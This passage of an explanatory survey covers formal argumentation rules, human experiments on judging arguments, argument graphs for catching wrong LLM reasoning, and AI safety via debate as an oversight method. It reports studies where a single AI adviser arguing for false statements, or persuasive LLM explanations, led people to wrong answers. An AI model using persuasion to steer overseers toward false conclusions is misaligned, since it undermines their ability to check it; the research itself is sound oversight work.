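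Their other method, which applies the grounded rule to conflicting evidence, did better, reaching 80.33 per cent on CONFACT. In this method, an LLM gives the final answer after receiving all the passages, their credibility scores and a list of the passages that the rule accepts. With ten passages, the rule accepted all of them for 73 per cent of the claims in CONFACT, 82 per cent in AVeriTeC and 94 per cent in DeepFact-Bench, so for those claims the list did not help the LLM choose between passages.

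## Experiments on whether people judge arguments as the formal rules do

People who oversee a debate rarely have an answer key, so they have to check a verdict using its explanation. In the software debate, the explanation is that a stands because c and d defeat b, and f defeats e. This makes sense only to readers who accept *reinstatement*, the principle that an argument recovers once something defeats its attacker. The grounded rule applies this principle in full, while DF-QuAD usually lets an argument recover only in part.

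### How far belief recovers

The first experiments on reinstatement come from Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other places in Dubai and gave them six short debates, such as this one:

- A: The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
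- B: Someone changed the battery today, so it is working.
- C: The garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

Participants saw A alone, then A with B, then all three arguments. Each time they rated A's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average rating fell from 5.9 to 4.0 when B appeared and rose to 5.2 when C appeared. The final rating was still statistically significantly lower than the first, whereas the grounded rule accepts A equally in both cases.

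Part of the gap may have a simple cause. A separate group of 18 people rated B's conclusion at 5.1 on its own and 4.1 next to C. Since 4 means "as false as true", they still found B about half credible, and someone who half believes an objection has reason to keep some doubt about its target. Gradual rules work in a similar way. To compare them with people, one can convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, use the ratings of B as its strength, calculate A's strength and convert it back:

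| Arguments shown | People | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| A and B | 4.0 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| A, B and C | 5.2 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

This comparison is rough because different people rated A and B, but it suggests that a half-believed objection weakens an argument more under DF-QuAD than in people's judgment.

Rahwan and colleagues also suggested that participants may put their own objections aside for the sake of the experiment, until the experimenter raises one and they start to think of others. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen tested this idea online in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, with three groups of 130 volunteers, of whom 309 finished. The first group repeated the original procedure, and its average rating fell from 5.61 for A alone to 5.21 for all three arguments. The second group saw all the arguments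 at once, so no objection came as a surprise, but its average of 5.12 was not significantly different. The third group first read general rules that hinted at the coming objections. Its ratings were higher throughout, but the gap remained. Incomplete recovery therefore seems to be a real effect, and surprise does not explain it.

### Which way an attack runs

Rahwan and colleagues assumed that B attacks A but A does not attack B. Yet according to A the battery is not working, and according to B it is, so each contradicts the other. If participants thought that A and B attack each other, and that B and C do too, the grounded rule would accept none of the three arguments. Some doubt about A would then be consistent with the rule.

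Cramer and Guillaume checked how people interpret such conflicts in *Directionality of Attacks in Natural Language Argumentation*. They asked 27 students to accept, reject or remain undecided about each argument in 50 pairs. They counted accepting one argument and rejecting the other as a one-way attack, and indecision about both as a mutual attack. In a second study, 14 researchers in formal argumentation marked the attacks they saw in 17 sets of arguments.

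| How the second argument attacks the first | Students: one-way | Students: mutual | Experts: one-way | Experts: mutual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It contradicts a premise, as in the car example | 16% | 69% | 42% | 52% |
| It says that the source is untrustworthy | 77% | 4% | 65% | 0.4% |
| It denies a general rule | 81% | 4% | 86% | 14% |
| It cites newer research | 56% | 38% | 36% | 57% |
| It cites newer research that corrects the older study | 83% | 4% | 89% | 11% |

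The "one-way" columns count only attacks in the direction the researchers intended. Most students and about half of the experts saw a mutual attack where Rahwan and colleagues had intended a one-way attack.

A single difference of this kind can change a verdict. In the software debate, f attacks e by giving the earlier outage another cause, but a reader could reasonably think that e also attacks f. If that attack is added, nothing settles the dispute between e and f, so the grounded extension shrinks to {c, d} and the rule no longer accepts a.

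### Which rule predicts people's answers

In a second experiment, Rahwan and colleagues asked 47 people about cases where the grounded rule and preferred semantics disagree. For example, one argument was that Cody does not fly and so cannot escape by flying, and the objection was that Cody is a bird and therefore flies. Some participants saw a single reply to the objection. Others saw two contradictory replies, one that Cody is a rabbit and the other that Cody is a cat. The grounded rule accepts nothing in the second case, because the two replies attack each other and no other argument breaks the tie. There are two preferred extensions, one for each reply, and both include the first argument because neither a rabbit nor a cat is a bird. Belief in the first argument recovered about equally in both groups, which supports preferred semantics over the grounded rule.

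Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, improved on this design with 130 students in Luxembourg. The researchers used types of attack that earlier participants had mostly read as intended. In one set of arguments, an old encyclopaedia says that amylase is an enzyme and a 2006 study denies it. Two later studies correct the 2006 study, but one concludes that amylase is a biologically active enzyme and the other that it is inactive. The students drew the attacks between the arguments, then accepted, rejected or remained undecided about each argument. They did both tasks alone, discussed them in groups of three to five, and answered again.

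Another set had three arguments that attacked one another in a circle, and each of them also attacked B, the only objection to A. Preferred semantics and the grounded rule both leave every argument undecided. A less familiar rule, CF2, picks as many compatible arguments from the circle as it can, without requiring them to defend themselves. It can pick only one, but any of the three defeats B, so CF2 accepts A.

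Over all the sets, CF2 predicted 72.4 per cent of the final answers, preferred semantics 68.0 per cent and the grounded rule 49.2 per cent. Guessing would get 33 per cent right. CF2's advantage over preferred semantics comes entirely from the circular set, which only 25 students judged. Of their 50 final answers about A and B, 28 agreed with CF2, 6 with preferred semantics and 16 with neither.

The grounded rule did much better in a study with harder graphs, which Cramer and Guillaume (2019) describe in *Technical report of “Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks”*. They invented an island whose inhabitants say where treasure is buried and which of their neighbours not to trust. This let them turn any graph into a story about which nobody had prior knowledge. They used twelve graphs containing 60 arguments in total. Each of the 61 students judged the arguments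 in half of the graphs, with a drawing beside the text. CF2 predicted 75.5 per cent of their answers, the grounded rule 75.0 per cent and preferred semantics 68.4 per cent.

But the grounded rule leaves 48 of those 60 arguments undecided, so someone who always ticked "undecided" would agree with it on 80 per cent of them. Cramer and Guillaume think many students did something like this whenever they were in doubt, because the task was demanding. They set aside 12 students whose answers were often inconsistent. Of the other 49, 22 kept to this cautious strategy and 27 did not. For those 27, CF2 predicted 79.8 per cent of the answers and the grounded rule 73.1 per cent. Agreement with the grounded rule may therefore reflect caution or fatigue, and an overseer who finds its verdict reasonable has not necessarily followed the reasoning.

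The students who accepted that amylase is an enzyme had good grounds, since both later studies agree on that point. But contradictory replies can also raise doubts. If one engineer says that a colleague tested payments on Monday and another says that nobody did so before Friday, a manager may wonder whether anybody tested them at all. Rahwan and colleagues mention that Horty (2002) found most people suspicious of an example with this structure. The two cases have the same arrows, so a rule that uses only the arrows must treat them the same way.

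### Whether a drawing helps

In *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022) tested principles that researchers use to assess gradual rules. They analysed the answers of 96 master's students in Belgrade who had no background in argumentation theory. All took a short tutorial with drawings and then rated the strength of arguments from 1 to 4 in 16 tasks. In each task, one group saw the text and a drawing of the graph, while the other saw only the text.

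One principle, *anonymity*, requires that a ranking depend only on the pattern of attacks. In one task, two historians say that a painter had only one wife, but disagree about whether she was Serbian or Polish, and Roger says that the painter had several. In another, two detectives say that Carla killed Charlotte, but disagree about the weapon, and Carla's son says that she is innocent. The two graphs have the same shape, so someone who ranks the historians equally and above Roger should also rank the detectives equally and above the son.

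In the five pairs of tasks that tested this, 7 to 49 per cent of the text-only group complied, compared with 49 to 74 per cent of the group with drawings. The largest difference was between 7.3 per cent with text only and 64.9 per cent with drawings. When three arguments in a single task had equivalent positions, 24.4 per cent of the text-only group rated them equally, compared with 82.5 per cent of the group with drawings. Compliance varied widely between principles, but Vesic and colleagues report that it was consistently higher with drawings.

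A second study, reported in *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles*, only partly replicated this. Drawings helped again, but not with newly tested principles such as reinstatement. A short tutorial improved compliance with several principles, and people who were given no drawing did better if they drew the graph themselves.

However, complying with anonymity is an odd goal for an overseer, because a reader who knows that one of the detectives has a record of fabricating evidence should not rate the two equally. DF-QuAD can reflect this difference in the base scores, but a drawing with only letters and arrows may distract readers from the content.

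### Whether LLMs rank arguments as a gradual rule does

LLMs often judge debates too. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) compared LLMs' rankings of arguments with those of QuAD, the earlier rule that DF-QuAD was meant to repair. They used 19 debates from DebatePedia, a collection of arguments for and against various claims, and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*. QuAD computed its rankings from the graphs, with every base score set to 0.5. The LLMs (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B) received only the text of the arguments, in order, and had to rank them by logical strength and by their attacks and supports.

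The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Prompt | DebatePedia | *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Three examples | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with three examples | 0.46 | 0.35 |

GPT-4o had the highest single correlation on DebatePedia, 0.54. Correlations were lower for long debates. With the best prompt, the average was 0.43 for the play's act with 11 arguments, 0.28 for the act with 33, and 0.33 for the act with 39. When Sanayei and colleagues changed the order of the arguments without changing the graph, Llama's correlation using the same prompt fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. Llama had apparently relied partly on the flow of the conversation.

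These models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to what current ones can do. Even a better model would lose marks for ranking a well-documented fact above a wild guess when nobody attacks or supports either, because every base score is 0.5 and QuAD therefore gives both the same strength. Sanayei and colleagues justify using QuAD as the standard partly by citing the Belgrade study as evidence that its principles align closely with human judgment. But that study tested principles, not QuAD's rankings, and many participants who saw only text, as the LLMs did, departed from anonymity.

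### When a person and a rule disagree

Suppose an engineer reads the dispute tree for the software and still doubts that the change is safe, although the grounded rule accepts a. The engineer may be reasoning badly. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that people are generally very poor at reasoning with probabilities, and that this does not count against probability theory. A rule for arguments could likewise be right even if most people depart from it. Some evidence supports this reading, since people's answers came closer to several of the rules' principles after a tutorial or with a drawing. Discussion also helped the students in Luxembourg, who found 64 per cent of the intended attacks when working alone and 80 per cent after discussion, though Guillaume and colleagues acknowledge that some may simply have followed the majority. On this reading, the engineer needs a clearer explanation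 and should then accept the verdict.

The other possibility is that the engineer has a good reason the graph or the rule leaves out. Participants often brought in such reasons, even when their instructions told them not to. *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2018), an earlier report on the 130 students, describes a news story in which Donald Trump shot a lion. The argument based on it is accepted under every standard rule, but only 40 per cent of the students accepted it, and another 40 per cent rejected it. Cramer and Guillaume suspect that some found the story implausible. Judgements of plausibility interfere with an experiment on logical form, but they would be sensible in a real debate.

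The engineer may think that tests which missed one module could have missed others. Neither c nor d counters this objection, so it should be added to the graph as a new attack on a. The grounded rule would then reject a until somebody answered the objection. Under DF-QuAD, giving the objection a base score of 0.05 would be enough to lower a from 0.525 to just below 0.5. Or the engineer may think that e also attacks f, in which case the graph is missing an arrow from e to f.

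If the engineer accepts every argument and arrow but still thinks that an answered objection should weaken the argument it attacks, the dispute is about the rule, and adding arguments will not settle it. ArgLLM-App lets users choose the rule, but the Dutch police's system does not. Some researchers would change the rule for everyone. *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments*, for example, proposes a variant of CF2 with human judgments in mind. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues object that evidence of how people argue cannot by itself establish how they should argue.

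A system could try to locate the disagreement by asking the engineer to draw the graph and running the rule on it. If the result matches the engineer's own verdict, the dispute is probably about the graph. The students' drawings give some reason for caution, because CF2 predicted 72.4 per cent of their final answers from the graphs the researchers had intended, but only 63.6 per cent from the graphs the students had drawn themselves. People do not always draw what they have in mind, or they do not use the drawing when they judge.

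For reinstatement, the second reading fits the evidence better, because people had reason to see the attacks as mutual and still half believed the objection. A system should therefore ask which argument, arrow or score an engineer disputes before judging whether the engineer's lingering doubt is an error. If the engineer can name one, the system can rerun the rule with the change and show the new objection to the other side. If the engineer has gone through the whole tree and can name nothing, the doubt is weaker evidence against the verdict, though it may still be a reason to check the tests again.

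## Graphionale and other tests of whether people catch wrong answers

An engineer can dispute a wrong argument only after noticing it. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an argument graph helps people notice wrong arguments. The study gave 204 people in the United States a series of puzzles with an LLM's reasoning, which some people received as text and others as a graph. The reasoning led to a wrong answer in a third of the puzzles.

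### The same reasoning in two formats

For each puzzle, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the question and an answer and had it build an argument graph, with links for support and objection, that led to that answer even when it was wrong. GPT-5.4 then turned the same graph into text with headings and bullet points, so both groups received the same reasoning. Each box in the graph showed only a few key words until the reader pointed at it, and readers could open and close branches.

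The graphs for wrong answers had faults that a reader could find. The researchers checked 60 of these graphs and found that half contained a false conclusion drawn from sound evidence, 43 per cent contained false evidence, and 17 per cent left out a necessary clue. Graphs for right answers had almost none of these faults.

Each participant worked on either verbal or visual puzzles, in one format only. In an easy verbal puzzle, participants worked out when somebody could have gone to the park, given what that person was doing at other times. In a hard one, they worked out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. In the visual puzzles, they identified the panel missing from a grid of shapes. Everyone had five easy and ten hard puzzles. They first answered each puzzle alone, then read the reasoning and gave a final answer. The reasoning was wrong for one of the easy puzzles and four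 of the hard ones.

Wang and colleagues used these measures:

- *Over-trust* is the share of puzzles with wrong reasoning on which a person's final answer is the LLM's wrong answer.
- *Under-trust* is the share of puzzles with right reasoning on which a person rejects the LLM's right answer.
- *Error correction* is the share of puzzles with wrong reasoning on which a person gives the right answer.

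Error correction is harder than avoiding over-trust, because somebody who rejects the LLM's wrong answer can still choose another wrong one.

### Better on verbal puzzles, worse on visual ones

The table shows how the results changed when people had the graph instead of the text.

| Measure | Hard verbal puzzles | All visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | −0.199 | no significant change |
| Error correction | +0.182 | −0.233 |
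| Under-trust | no significant change | +0.186 |

On the hard verbal puzzles, people with the graph followed the wrong answers they were shown about 20 percentage points less often than people without it, and their rate of right answers rose by nearly as much. This is good evidence that a graph can help people find a fault in an argument.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the graph helps with verbal reasoning only when the puzzle is hard, but the evidence that it doesn't help on easy puzzles is weak. Their averages imply that over-trust also fell by about 0.09 on easy verbal puzzles. The drop was not significant, but each person saw just one easy puzzle with wrong reasoning, so a real effect would have been difficult to detect.

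The graph may also have made people reject slightly more right answers. Four of the ten hard puzzles had wrong reasoning, so a fall of 0.199 in over-trust should by itself have raised the share of sound decisions by 0.080. The actual rise was 0.057, which narrowly missed significance. The shortfall implies that under-trust rose by about 0.04. If that increase is real, the graph would lower the share of sound decisions when the LLM was wrong on fewer than about one question in six. Among people who enjoy demanding thinking, the graph reduced over-trust more but also increased under-trust more, which gives this worry some support.

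The visual puzzles show how a graph can hinder checking. To check a statement about sizes or shades, a reader has to find the right shapes in the picture and compare them, and many participants asked for markings on the picture. People with the graph still spent less time on each puzzle than people with text, 28.2 seconds compared with 36.7. Wang and colleagues think the graph's tidy structure gave people a feeling of understanding that replaced checking.

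### What people liked

For both kinds of puzzle, the format with the higher satisfaction ratings had the worse results. Among people given verbal puzzles, those who saw the graph rated their satisfaction 0.76 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 7, than those who saw text, and they found the graph more demanding. Among people given visual puzzles, those who saw the graph rated their satisfaction 0.74 points higher and also found it more helpful and engaging. Each person saw only one format, so these are differences between groups and don't show which format an individual would choose after trying both.

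Part of the dissatisfaction may have arisen because the graph helped people notice errors. One participant complained, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic," and then stopped trusting the AI. That loss of trust is uncomfortable but reasonable when a third of the reasoning is wrong.

People sometimes prefer the format that helps them most. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Nguyen, 2025) reports a study in which 125 people looked for errors in solutions to mathematical problems. They found 73.5 per cent of the errors with ordinary step-by-step text, 80.6 per cent with an interactive version of the text, and 85.6 per cent with an interactive graph, which was also the version they preferred. The interactive text alone gave more than half of the graph's improvement over ordinary text.

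Since ratings and results can come apart like this, a study that collects only ratings cannot settle whether an explanation helps. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, asked eight physicians to consider ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. Each patient had had an epileptic seizure, a faint or a seizure with a psychological cause. After making their own diagnosis, the physicians rated three short arguments:

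- an argument from features that support the diagnosis;
- an argument from changes that would have pointed to another diagnosis;
- an argument that rules out the other diagnoses.

The physicians found the argument from supporting features the easiest to understand and the most plausible, but in most cases they would not have used any of the three to explain the diagnosis to a colleague. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the predictions were, and that the arguments followed the same pattern whether a case was simple or ambiguous. They also gave low ratings to arguments that rule out other diagnoses, although their own explanations often did the same.

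These comments from experienced specialists are useful, but the study did not measure whether an argument improved a diagnosis or whether the physicians would catch a wrong one. All eight made the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases before reading any argument, so a test of accuracy could have shown little improvement. The researchers generated the arguments by filling fixed sentence patterns with the output of standard methods for explaining machine-learning models, and used no formal semantics.

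### When checking is worth the effort

Many earlier experiments had found that explanations do not stop people from following an AI system when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that people might sensibly skip checking an explanation because it was often as much work as doing the task. In five experiments with 731 people, they varied how much work checking took and what a right answer was worth.

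The participants had to find which of four possible exits from a maze was correct. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people also received an explanation, usually a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced over-trust on large mazes, which take a long time to solve alone, but made no notable difference on small and medium ones. A list of written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than a suggestion without an explanation, because following the list through the maze is laborious too. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In another test, they were willing to give up more of their pay for a highlighted path than for written directions.

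This account fits the results from Graphionale. For a verbal puzzle, a graph lets the reader check one step against one or two clues. For a visual puzzle, the graph's statements are more like the written directions, since the reader has to match each one to the picture.

It also suggests that a dispute tree, or a table of how far each score can move before the verdict changes, makes it easier for the engineer with the software debate to find out that f matters, but not to check f. The engineer still has to open the report on the outage, and a busy engineer may trust the verdict instead. If so, a link from f to the relevant page of the report could help more than a better drawing of the graph.

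The most striking result came from the version in which the path turned blue after going through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. A program can detect a wall, but to colour d because the software change can actually reach the payment module, it would already need the fact that the debate was supposed to establish.

### Explanations for one answer or for several

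Explanations can also persuade people to follow a wrong answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether somebody earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone received a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. One group received only the prediction, and the others also received an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

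The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but they made people follow the predictions more often. In an exploratory analysis, this increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. The Dutch experiments on citizen trust could not rule out this pattern.

Only the neutral explanation, a plain, reasonable-sounding paragraph, clearly increased reliance compared with the prediction alone, so strong rhetoric was not the main cause. The effect was smaller for the extremely persuasive explanations, possibly because people found them unconvincing.

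*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a similar effect in a study of decisions about tutoring. A written account of the AI system's reasoning made people follow its wrong suggestions more often, while highlighting within the text had no significant effect. Expertise helped only modestly. When participants saw only the AI system's labels, tutors followed 66 per cent of the wrong ones, and people recruited online followed about 76 per cent.

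Each of these explanations supports a single answer. The graph behind a computed verdict also contains the losing side's arguments. Seeing them might make readers more critical, but none of these experiments tested that. *Evaluative AI* goes further by showing the evidence for and against several options without recommending one. Yin and colleagues, who propose building it on argument graphs, worry that a recommendation followed by an explanation makes people fix on the recommended answer, which they may then follow or dismiss without much thought.

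In their medical example, symptoms such as fever and cough support or attack possible diagnoses, and the diagnoses in turn support or attack treatments. With every base score at 0.5, the gradual rule gives these final strengths:

| Treatment | Final strength |
|---|---|
| Antiviral drugs | 0.40 |
| Antibiotics | 0.40 |
| Bronchodilator, which opens the airways | 0.31 |

A system with a threshold of 0.5 would reject all three treatments, and a system that had to recommend one would need some way to break the tie. Given the ranking, the doctor can sensibly ask whether the infection is viral or bacterial, and the graph contains the relevant evidence.

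But the tie makes this a favourable example. If antiviral drugs had scored 0.45, many doctors would probably treat the top of the list as a recommendation, even though Yin and colleagues stress that the ranking is not a final decision. Their principles do not prevent this, because they govern how the system ranks options, not how people respond. One principle requires two options with identical evidence to rank equally. Another forbids ranking an option below a rival when the evidence against both is equivalent and the option has all of the rival's supporting evidence and more. The proposal is a position paper and includes no test with people.

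*Evaluative AI* may work better if people weigh the evidence before they see any ranking. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who could see a model's suggestions adopted them 77 per cent of the time when the model was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. People did not over-trust the model this way when they answered smaller parts of a question without seeing its answers. A system could likewise ask the doctor how well the fever fits each diagnosis before showing its own scores.

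### Contesting a computed verdict

None of these experiments tested what an overseer of a machine-judged debate would have to do. In Graphionale, the LLM drew the graph to fit an answer it had already received, while DF-QuAD computes the verdict from the graph. A wrong answer in Graphionale therefore usually came with a faulty step, but DF-QuAD can calculate a wrong verdict with no faulty step if an argument is false. The puzzles also contained everything people needed to check the reasoning, whereas the software graph does not contain the code. Participants could only read the graph, not change it. Wang and colleagues name editable graphs as a key direction for future work.

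*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM extracts claims, evidence and objections from a set of documents into an editable graph. Users can add or remove arguments and links, mark a piece of evidence as questioned, or set it aside to see what depends on it. The LLM can also propose changes, which take effect only if the user accepts them. After a change, the system updates its count of the evidence for and against the claim, and the LLM writes a new assessment. No argumentation semantics computes this assessment, so a change is not guaranteed to move it in the expected direction.

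One of their scenarios shows why someone might need to contest such a graph. A researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when doctors add it to an existing treatment. The system finds 16 items in favour and four against, but 12 of the 16 come from studies of mice. In the one trial with patients, 27.7 per cent responded to the combination, compared with 36.0 per cent for the existing treatment alone. The researcher marks the mouse studies as questionable evidence about people and narrows the claim to mice.

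A formal rule could easily have led to the same mistake as the count. Suppose each of the 16 supporting items has a strength of 0.3, each of the four opposing items has 0.5, and the claim starts at 0.5. DF-QuAD then gives the claim a strength of 0.53 and accepts it. To overturn this verdict by changing only the strength of the trial result, the researcher would have to raise that strength above about 0.97.

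The researcher in this scenario is fictional, so the scenario shows what GroundWork makes possible but not how people use it. Vink and colleagues also showed the system to four professionals (a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist) in guided sessions of about an hour. The lawyer explained that one Supreme Court decision can outweigh a larger number of lower-court rulings, which a count of supporting items would miss. The sessions did not measure whether the professionals caught errors or compare GroundWork with another tool.

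Some systems, such as ArgLLM-App, combine a formal rule with contestation. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes another, a demonstration system for exploring legal cases such as *Popov v. Hayashi*, a dispute over who owned a baseball. Users can see which conclusions the formal rule accepts and open a tree of challenges and defences for any of them. They can then change the facts, the rules or the priority between two conflicting rules.

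As of December 2026, however, no published experiment appears to have measured whether computed verdicts become more accurate when people contest them. Such an experiment could adapt the measures from Graphionale. Over-trust would be the share of wrong verdicts that people leave in place, and under-trust would be the share of right verdicts that they overturn. If only two verdicts are possible, overturning a wrong one also corrects it.

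The experiment would need to report how often people overturn wrong verdicts and how often they overturn right ones, because a system that makes verdicts easy to overturn could increase both. Suppose a rule gets 80 of 100 debates right, and people overturn half of the wrong verdicts and 10 per cent of the right ones. They correct 10 verdicts and spoil 8, which leaves 82 right. If they overturned 15 per cent of the right verdicts instead, they would spoil 12 and leave 78 right, fewer than the rule got right alone. A comparison group should see the same graphs without being able to change them, since Graphionale suggests that reading a graph can by itself help people find errors.

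## How well people judge AI debates without a computed verdict

Someone who doubts a computed verdict can ignore it and read the debate. If people judge about as well that way, the graph and the rule add work without improving oversight. A computed and explained verdict therefore has to beat the accuracy of unaided readers.

### Debate as a method of oversight

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only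 two weeks. The judge has to follow only this line of argument, not every possible argument about holidays. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting. They also worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear, and suggested a majority vote of several judges as one remedy.

Under the grounded rule, Bali would win whether or not the expedited service existed. A good reason to have a human judge is that they may know something about passports.

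### 507 human judgments

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested how far such debates move people towards the truth. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology. One true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false statement paired with it was that the country only funded exploratory research and then gave up on the idea as unworkable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

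Participants, recruited online, first said what they believed about a general question, such as whether anybody has built a working supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues used these answers to include roughly equal numbers of people who were right and wrong. Each participant then chose between the two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate and chose again. In a comparison condition called *consultancy*, participants instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true or the false statement.

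| Condition | Sample | Right before | Right after | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 80 people | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before discussion with two LLMs | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
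| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The samples in the first five rows add up to 493, not the stated total of 507. The last row reuses answers from other rows. Most of the p-values come from McNemar's test, which compares how many people switched from wrong to right with how many switched the other way. The third row's test instead compares the final answers with guessing, because the questions before and after were different. All the p-values are corrected for the number of tests.

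Among the 92 people who only read a debate, 54 began with the wrong answer and 19 of them switched to the right one. Of the 38 who began with the right answer, only 4 abandoned it. People who questioned a single adviser changed their minds more often, but they switched to the wrong answer about as often as to the right one. Of the 39 who began with the wrong answer, 16 switched to the right one, and of the 41 who began with the right answer, 18 switched to a wrong one. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73, a bigger increase than among the people who read a debate.

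The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent probably overstates the gain from reading a debate. This group started below 50 per cent, and its 53 right answers out of 92 are not clearly better than chance. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anybody, and they gained only 11.0 and 3.8 points. The three groups together went from 157 right answers out of 324 to 190, or from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. This gain of ten points is smaller than the first group's sixteen but rests on many more people, and about 59 per cent is also a better figure for the baseline.

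Carro and colleagues do not report a direct comparison of debate and the single adviser for human judges. By a rough calculation from their figures, the difference in gains would pass a simple significance test before any correction, but the difference in final accuracy would not. Besides using different numbers of AI systems, the conditions differed in that people could question the adviser but could only read the debate.

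An earlier experiment supports the comparison. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people with known views on COVID-19 judge factual claims about it, in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with the adviser, a significant difference. People who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when the adviser argued for a false one. Most of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views. For sceptics, the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

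### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues calculated the weighted vote, which looks like the best result in the table, from individual answers, and nobody actually voted in a group. They formed the 72 groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate, and weighted each answer by the person's reported confidence. A plain majority vote within the same groups was right 62.5 per cent of the time, so weighting changed the number of correct groups by only two.

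Most of the improvement over a single judge is what arithmetic would predict. If three people are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.586 this gives 0.628, almost exactly the result for the plain majority. Under the same formula, the majority is less accurate than one person whenever p is below 0.5. This matters for the worry that people believe what they want to hear, because a vote cannot remove a bias that most of the voters share. The weighted vote was right in 31 of 36 cases when most group members began with the right general belief, but in only 16 of 36 when most began with the wrong one.

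Discussing the debate in groups did not make people more accurate either. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People's confidence before any discussion was a better guide to whether they were right. Among those who had read a debate alone or had not yet discussed it, people who reported a confidence of at least 85 were right 75 per cent of the time, though they made up only about 28 per cent of the sample.

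### LLMs as judges

The same debates gave mixed results when LLMs judged them. These are the results without any instructions about what the judge should believe, from about 200 debates per model:

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
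| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The paper's title is too sweeping for the results in this table. GPT-5.2 improved, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline narrowly missed significance. The five larger models finished between 79 and 96 per cent, far above the human judges. They had probably seen most of the facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be persuaded to abandon a correct answer. Newer models have since replaced most of these judges, so the individual figures matter less than their spread.

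The order of the arguments badly affected the three small models. Llama was right 83.3 per cent of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42.4 per cent when it came second. A formal rule has an advantage over such a judge because its verdict does not depend on order, although an LLM that builds the graph may reintroduce the same weakness.

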